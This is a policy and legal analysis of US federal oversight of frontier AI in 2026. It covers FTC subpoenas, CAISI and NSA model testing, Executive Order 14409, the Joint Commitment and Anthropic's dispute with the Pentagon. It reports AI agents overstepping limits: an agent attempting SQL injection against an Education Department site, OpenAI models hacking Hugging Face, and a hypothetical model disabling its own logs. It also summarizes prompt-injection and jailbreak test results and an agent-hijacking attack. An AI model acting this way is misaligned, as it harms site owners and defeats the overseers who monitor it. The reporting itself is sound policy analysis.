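The FTC can investigate an AI developer for deceptive or unfair practices without first showing that AI is a defense industry or that a chatbot's answer is an export. Under the agency's 1914 statute, a practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

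Axios reported on September 30, 2026, that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Walker 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The FTC soon confirmed to CBS News that it was investigating those and other AI companies. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony.

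The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarizes Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency wanted records on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, quotes OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively." Axios's source said the FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations later and to make top AI executives testify about their products.

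The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. The agency could argue, for example, that a company misled customers if it advertised strong safeguards while knowing that its models regularly escaped them. An unfairness case would not need a false statement, but the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers, which is difficult if a model only tried to break into a website and failed.

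The FTC could close the investigation without acting. It could also negotiate a settlement, which often binds a company for 20 years, or bring a case before its own administrative judge or a federal court. An order could require outside audits or stop a company from using a product in certain ways. In 2023, for example, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves.

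The FTC usually cannot collect civil penalties for a first violation of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, although it can if a company later violates an order. Its orders must also state clearly what companies have to do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order's requirement of "reasonable" data security was too vague to enforce. An order requiring Anthropic only to make its models safe could fail for the same reason.

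The FTC's willingness to use its authority also changes with the administration. In December 2025 it cited Trump's AI Action Plan in canceling an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. Ten months later it was demanding safety records from the two best-known AI companies under the same statute.

### Medical devices and cars

The FDA's power over a product depends on what the product is for. The agency can regulate software sold to find strokes in brain scans as a medical device, but it usually cannot regulate a general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about the same scans if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis. In 2016, Congress narrowed the FDA's power by exempting some software that helps doctors make decisions, provided they can check the basis of its advice.

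Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually acts after a car is on the road. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change the software of its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The robotaxi company Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

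Both agencies direct their demands at whoever makes the finished car or device. If a carmaker builds a voice assistant on a general-purpose model, NHTSA can order a recall when the assistant distracts drivers, but the agency has no similar power when someone uses the same model to write malware.

### OpenAI's agents on federal websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had interacted with several federal websites in unexpected ways. The agents collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and Census Bureau data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen nonpublic information or changed anything.

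The research lab Transluce found that AI agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site on June 17. They also tried a basic SQL injection, slipping a database command into a web request to get around the site's normal limits, but the attempt apparently failed. The agents seemed to be working on a test question about school counselors and bullying, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempt to the company.

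A power to block the release of unsafe products would probably have come too late, because OpenAI was reviewing what its agents had done online during training and evaluation, before release. CAISI could have examined the agents only if OpenAI had invited it. Biden's reporting rule might have given BIS the right to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests, but not to make the company change them. An export control letter could have barred foreign employees from accessing a model, but Americans could have continued the same experiment.

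During the incident, the agencies that ran the websites could have blocked or slowed the traffic if they had recognized it. CISA could have issued an emergency directive telling civilian agencies to fix a weakness or look for similar requests, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to disconnect its agents. The Justice Department would have needed a court order to compel that, and someone would first have had to work out whose agents they were. Transluce informed the Education Department on September 25, 100 days after the attempt.

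Afterwards, the Justice Department could investigate under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize such cases when people use AI agents to get data unlawfully. The SEC and Census visits look like a weak case because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting data from public websites probably does not violate the act, even when the owner objects.

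The SQL injection would be a better case, since attempts are also crimes. But prosecutors cannot charge software, so they would have to show that OpenAI or someone working there intended the break-in, and the company may only have told its agents to find some statistics. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that existing law may offer no clear way to hold companies responsible.

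Intent might become easier to prove as companies learn what their agents do. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), state attorneys general then faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. A company that ignored such a warning would find it harder to call the next break-in an accident. The Education Department attempt, however, happened a month before OpenAI's disclosure.

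Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9, accusing the company's agents of hijacking public websites to coordinate "rogue operations" (Blumenthal, 2026). A single senator's questions have no legal force, though a congressional committee can issue subpoenas. The FTC's demands have more immediate force because OpenAI can end up in court if it refuses to answer them.

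### Old statutes in court

An agency that applies an old law to AI has to expect a challenge over what the law means. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means.

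An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a court, especially if the agency has held it consistently for years. Commerce lacks that consistency on remote access to software, because its 2026 letter departed from positions it had published since 2009. Congress can also deliberately leave a decision to an agency, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate." The word "unfair" in its statute gives the FTC similar discretion, within the limits Congress later set.

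Courts are more suspicious when an agency claims a very large power under an old law. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a Labor Department rule, based on a 1970 workplace safety law, that would have required workers at large companies to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. The Court wanted clearer permission from Congress for a measure affecting 84 million people. A general licensing system for AI built on export or consumer protection law would face the same objection. Judges have also ruled against narrower uses of old laws. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had violated a supply-chain statute.

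*Loper Bright* may matter less for export controls than for other powers. The decision interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually challenge federal agencies, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the act's provisions on court review. A developer would probably have to argue that Commerce had acted completely outside its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, which is harder to prove. Anthropic also had a practical reason not to sue, since it needed Commerce's cooperation to bring its models back quickly.

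People who think existing powers are enough can point to that speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, while Congress has debated AI for years without passing a general safety law. Broad statutes also let agencies deal with problems nobody predicted. The FTC did not need a new law to ask about agents that escape their tests, and prosecutors do not need one to charge a person who deliberately uses AI to break into a bank. Kessler told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

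That argument is convincing for fraud, deliberate hacking and defective cars. It is much weaker for frontier models before release, where no federal agency has a settled power to demand tests or regular reports. The export controls on Fable were a poor substitute. They restricted access by nationality to address a possible flaw in the model's safeguards, and they cut off Americans whom the law allowed to use it. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical evidence.

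At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

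## Voluntary access: how companies let the government test models

Several leading developers let the government test their models long before Commerce used those tools on Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026, and like the first two companies, they did so without any law requiring it.

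### How CAISI tests a model

A test begins when a developer offers CAISI a model, often before releasing it. The agreements also allow joint research and tests after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. If a public chatbot refuses to write malware, evaluators learn that its safeguards work, but not whether the model is capable of writing it.

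The evaluators then give the model tasks that bear on national security. To measure hacking ability, for example, they can put the model in a closed computer network and count how many planted flaws it finds and exploits. Comparing its score with those of earlier models shows whether a dangerous task has become easier. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which helps with subjects such as nuclear weapons, where the correct answer to a test question may be secret.

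CAISI shares its findings with the company, which decides what to do about them. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker could combine them with a trick for hijacking AI agents to take over the agent's computer and pose as the user on websites the user had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

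OpenAI had a commercial reason to act quickly because the flaws put its own customers at risk. A company has less to gain from holding back a model that might help a stranger build a weapon, and CAISI cannot require it to delay release. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but did not say how often companies changed a model as a result. Tests can also miss weaknesses. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards after the government had helped test it.

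### Two published evaluations

In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint evaluation of o1, an OpenAI model they had tested before its release. The American team tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into deliberately flawed software and find hidden text. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. It also solved three cryptography exercises that none of the others solved. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources.

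CAISI needed no agreement for its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could download the models and run them on its own servers. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

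The security differences were much wider. Evaluators planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would come across while doing a job. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models, and some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

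These numbers are useful to a company choosing a model to run its email. They are weaker evidence of China's intentions, because weak safeguards may only mean that DeepSeek spent less on them. The administration also wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI, and Lutnick presented the results as a warning against relying on it. Still, CAISI published its methods, so outsiders could judge the work. They may get fewer chances now, because the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

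### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2026 order created a second route for testing, this one centered on the NSA. Section 3 of the order contains the details.

Paragraph (a) tells officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. This could mean that the director only sets the threshold, but lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2026) read it as also letting the director decide whether a particular model qualifies. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a developer may not see how its own model scored.

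Paragraph (b) covers the voluntary framework, under which a developer can do any of the following:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

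The government has to protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against insiders who might leak or steal the model.

Paragraph (c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict Fable and Mythos.

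The order lets developers give the government early access to their models but does not require it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses. The access period lasts at most 30 days and ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many accounts wrongly describe the order as requiring a 30-day review before public release. Breaking Defense (2026) correctly called the framework voluntary but wrote of early access "for 30 days prior to publication." The introduction to *Noteworthy* (2026), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to a plan to vet models "30 days before they're released to the public."

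If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and utilities on March 31 and to everyone else on May 15, it could give the government access on March 1, on March 30 or not at all. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and the public release. It also does not specify what happens if officials have not finished testing when the 30 days run out.

### What existed after the deadline

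The order's 60 days ended on August 1, 2026. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had classified the benchmarks and thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had neither classified nor published the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

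On August 4 the White House went through the framework with staff from large technology companies. Afterwards three people familiar with it told Politico that it exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption is easy to defend for models that are already public, since the government can download them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. It makes less sense when an American developer is about to publish a powerful new model. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a check before release would be more valuable than it would be for a closed model. For now, open models are less capable than the best closed ones, as Politico notes.

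Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models." This could mean using a model through the company's own service, installing it on government computers or testing it for security, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers but did not say whether any had provided an unreleased model. A White House official said only that talks with industry about "next steps" were under way, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

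The secrecy annoyed people on both the left and the right, and in September a coalition of the two called on the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies received. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 6, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold (2026), *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

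VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing them down. VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models." The article does not name the models or the people who described these decisions. If the report is right, the practice is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement in July about GPT-5.6 that developers neither need nor receive permission. Under the order, a rejection would have no legal force, so it could work only if the developer complied.

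### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, the day Trump renamed AI, technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on that list. The signers included Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

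The accord outlines four layers of safety controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by a company's board, and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. For example, if a model in training learned to switch off the logs that record its actions, the company's own monitoring should catch it. If it does not, an outside auditor should notice that the monitoring is poor, and the board should be able to stop a release that the executives want.

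The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "self-policing and morally binding." No agency gained the right to inspect or fine the companies. The companies hire the auditors, as in financial audits, but AI auditors face nothing comparable to the federal standards for auditors of public companies or the penalties regulators can impose on those who do a bad job.

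The Super Intelligence Force is at least following the companies' progress, since it agreed in December on a deadline for hiring the auditors. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the FTC, which could bring a deception case if a company falsely told customers that it was keeping the commitment.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

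### A company that refuses

The executive order on AI contains no penalty for a developer that declines to show the government a model that is very good at hacking. The company might still have a harder time winning federal contracts, getting federal help with cybersecurity or becoming a trusted partner, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

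Vivek Chilukuri, who runs the technology program at CNAS, accepts that a voluntary system can work but doubts that it can last. He argues that if companies building the equivalent of cyber weapons can choose whether to work with the government, national security depends on their judgment and goodwill. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck counters in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" for what the president can order without a new law. This supports the order's legal design but does not resolve Chilukuri's concern about relying on goodwill.

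Other pressures make refusal less likely than the order's text suggests. Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, notes that developers will keep the government's "carrots and sticks" in mind, especially after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in their dispute over military uses. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. This pressure works best on companies that sell to the government or need its help, and would have much less effect on a small developer that does neither.

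Some of the industry now agrees with the critics. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, arguing that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing them. A large company can afford such a rule more easily than a new competitor can, but Microsoft would also have to submit any frontier models of its own.

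### A dispute over the threshold

A developer might consider its model an ordinary coding assistant while the NSA's director considers it a covered frontier model. Chilukuri points out that the order does not say how to settle such a disagreement. The developer could not sue under the order, which creates no legally enforceable rights. The label carries no legal duty, so the administration can argue that no appeal is needed, but the label could still be expensive for the developer if officials respond to it by asking for a delayed launch.

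The secrecy makes it harder to challenge the NSA's decision. James Sanders of CNAS calls the classified process unusual, because evaluators often keep test questions secret but routinely publish methods and results. He also notes that officials must either raise the threshold over time, so that it covers only the most advanced models, or keep it fixed, so that it covers more models every year. Outsiders cannot tell which they have chosen.

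There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which skills worry the NSA. De Mooy suggests borrowing from export controls, which have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified assessment methods. Hacking skill is much harder to quantify than key length, but the NSA could still publish the broad kinds of ability that count. De Mooy's other proposals, for a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority, would not require the NSA to reveal the test.

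### The NSA as judge

Daniel Remler of CNAS accepts that the NSA has the technical skill to make these decisions but sees no reason CAISI shouldn't make them, or at least share the lead. He also thinks putting an intelligence agency in charge may discourage allies from adopting American technology. VandeHei gives the opposite view, that only the NSA has the expertise and staff to red-team the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis.

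The case for having the NSA run hacking tests is strong, although CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that VandeHei exaggerates. Remler's point about allies is harder to answer, because the NSA both defends American military networks and breaks into foreign ones. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test US defenses and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A European bank might reasonably wonder whether the NSA would tell the bank about every flaw it found.

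Remler also expects friction because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work together. He wanted the White House to keep coordinating them, and the Super Intelligence Force, created four months later, partly does what he asked. VandeHei believes the NSA's hidden role almost certainly contributed to Trump's choice of Clayton to lead the force, since Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies.

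Companies and the government also decide together which trusted partners get the best defensive tools first. Chilukuri worries that allied countries will have to keep pleading for access. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had only just received Mythos when he wrote in June, about two months after Anthropic revealed it. He also doubts that rural hospitals and small utilities could use such a model well, because many have barely caught up with the security practices of ten years ago.

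The order partly addresses the problem with hospitals. It directs CISA to expand its defensive services, and the clearinghouse is supposed to help distribute software fixes, so a hospital could benefit without running a frontier model itself. That depends on CISA, and Michelle Nie, another CNAS commentator, worries about the agency's shrinking workforce and budget. The order makes no similar provision for allies, although it doesn't bar officials from choosing them as partners.

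### A model kept for internal use

AI companies use some of their strongest models for their own research before releasing them, and never release some of them. The 30-day window applies only to models that a company plans to release to others. Sanders thinks this limit could encourage companies to keep more of their work in-house.

The incentive is probably weak for now, because companies earn money by selling access to their models and can decline government review anyway. The gap is still serious, because OpenAI's agents visited federal websites during training and evaluation, when no upcoming release would have prompted anyone to call the NSA.

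The administration could point out that a developer may ask about a model "under development" and that CAISI has already tested unreleased models. The Joint Commitment's internal controls might also help. But in each case the company decides what the government learns, and officials may not know a model exists if the company does not mention it.

### A biological risk

A model could be poor at hacking but good at coaching a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The NSA's benchmark would not detect that coaching ability, because the order covers only cyber capabilities. Sanders also raises this limit.

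The government already has another route for testing models that pose biological or chemical risks. Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate these risks, and developers with testing agreements can bring it such a model. But there is no official threshold for biology and no planned period for the government's tests. Giving trusted partners early access, as the order proposes, would also work less well for biological risks. A bank that gets a hacking model early can repair its software before criminals get the same model, but a hospital has no equivalent way to protect its patients from a new virus. The most useful response would often be to strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release, and CAISI can only recommend either.

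### The NSA's cryptography request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic several weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The agency wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to a summary of the Times report (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

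VandeHei traces the issue to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

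On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict the Times, since an agency could ask for a pause in one area of research without trying to slow the whole field.

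Executive Order 14409 deals with access to models before release, so it does not cover a request like the NSA's, which reportedly aimed to influence what the companies studied. The agency also could not simply have classified the companies' results, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That would not normally include a private company's mathematics.

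The NSA had faced a similar problem with university researchers around 1980, when it feared that their papers on cryptography would help foreign governments. In 1981 an expert group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Some did, and the NSA could request changes but not require them.

In 2026 the companies reported a danger that no rule required them to disclose, and VandeHei credits their warnings with prompting the NSA to publish advice on replacing vulnerable encryption sooner than even the companies had expected. A pause in research would be harder to sustain than this cooperation, because the companies compete and a laboratory that stopped had no formal way to check that the others had done the same.

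## Purchasing: rules for the AI the government buys and uses

The government has more say over an AI company when buying from it. The NSA could only ask OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, but an agency can refuse to buy a model unless the company accepts its terms. Unlike a regulation, though, a purchasing term binds only companies that sell to the government, and a company can usually avoid it by giving up the sale.

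A president needs little new law to set rules for the AI that agencies buy and use, because agencies already have the power to make purchases and the president directs most of the officials who make them. Laws from 2020 and 2022 also require OMB, the president's budget office, to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. A president could, for example, order veterans' hospitals to stop using diagnostic software that nobody had tested on patients over 80. Forcing private hospitals to do the same would require a statute or a regulation based on one.

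### The checks on "high-impact" AI

OMB's main rules for agencies' own use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 3, 2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on access to housing, jobs, credit and government services, and on critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

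Software that scores benefits claims for fraud is high-impact if the score largely decides whether payments stop, even if a clerk signs every letter. Software that sorts the benefits office's mail is probably not high-impact. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and assessing people who apply for asylum. An agency can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but it must document the decision and publish a summary.

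For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, in ways that reflect real conditions
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment
- monitor the system after launch
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
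- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model may test the system by sending it questions. It may instead give the vendor test data and collect the results, in which case the vendor may run part of the test on its own product.

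Every agency must also have a chief AI officer, who keeps a list of its AI uses and tracks the high-impact ones. The officer can exempt a small, short pilot program from the checks, and can waive a check for a particular system after finding in writing that the check would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year, but it does not need OMB's approval. The officer must also promote AI within the agency, which gives them a reason to grant waivers readily.

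The memorandum creates no rights for the public. Someone who loses benefits because an agency skipped its tests would have to sue under another law.

Biden's rules, in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, were similar in structure but had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that Trump's version merged the two. Trump also dropped Biden's requirements that agencies tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead. Trump's main AI orders don't mention discrimination, but these rules keep a smaller role for it by requiring the impact assessment to describe plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

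### Contract terms

OMB's companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep control of their data and change suppliers later. A company may not train its commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent.

In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which carries out Trump's order against what he called "woke AI." The memo requires new contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the principles.

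The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls this the federal government's most significant AI regulation yet, because the world's largest buyer can influence how companies design their products. Such influence is plausible when a company sells much the same model to everyone. But the firm also notes that the memorandum does not ban any model and consists mostly of requests to vendors for information. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and largely sparing existing contracts.

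### What auditors found

An agency needs to know which AI systems it has before it can check them. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only 5 of the 20 had given complete information about each use. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

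GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282.

Both audits came out before the April 2026 deadline, so they are better evidence of how well agencies kept their lists than of whether high-impact systems passed the checks. But they suggest the checks will be hard to carry out, because agencies that struggled to describe 1,200 uses now have many more, often with fewer technical staff.

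### Testing military AI

M-25-21 does not apply to AI inside national security systems, such as those used to command troops or those that form part of a weapon. It therefore covers software that screens applicants for Pentagon office jobs but not software that picks targets. Intelligence agencies do not have to carry out the high-impact checks at all.

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 partly fills this gap by requiring defense and intelligence agencies to test their AI systems rigorously. The Pentagon already had Directive 3000.09, which calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and for senior officials to approve certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input.

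In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites evidence that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, before approving it. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to questions but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

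Such tests can show how well a model does a job, but they cannot resolve the question in the lawsuit, which was who decides which jobs the model may do.

### "All lawful uses"

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a request.

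That fall the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, later said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

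Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

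Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." The government later conceded in court that this wider ban had no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun dropping Claude. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

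### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon issued two formal designations in early March, each under a different statute. On March 9 Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage those systems. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation within weeks, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

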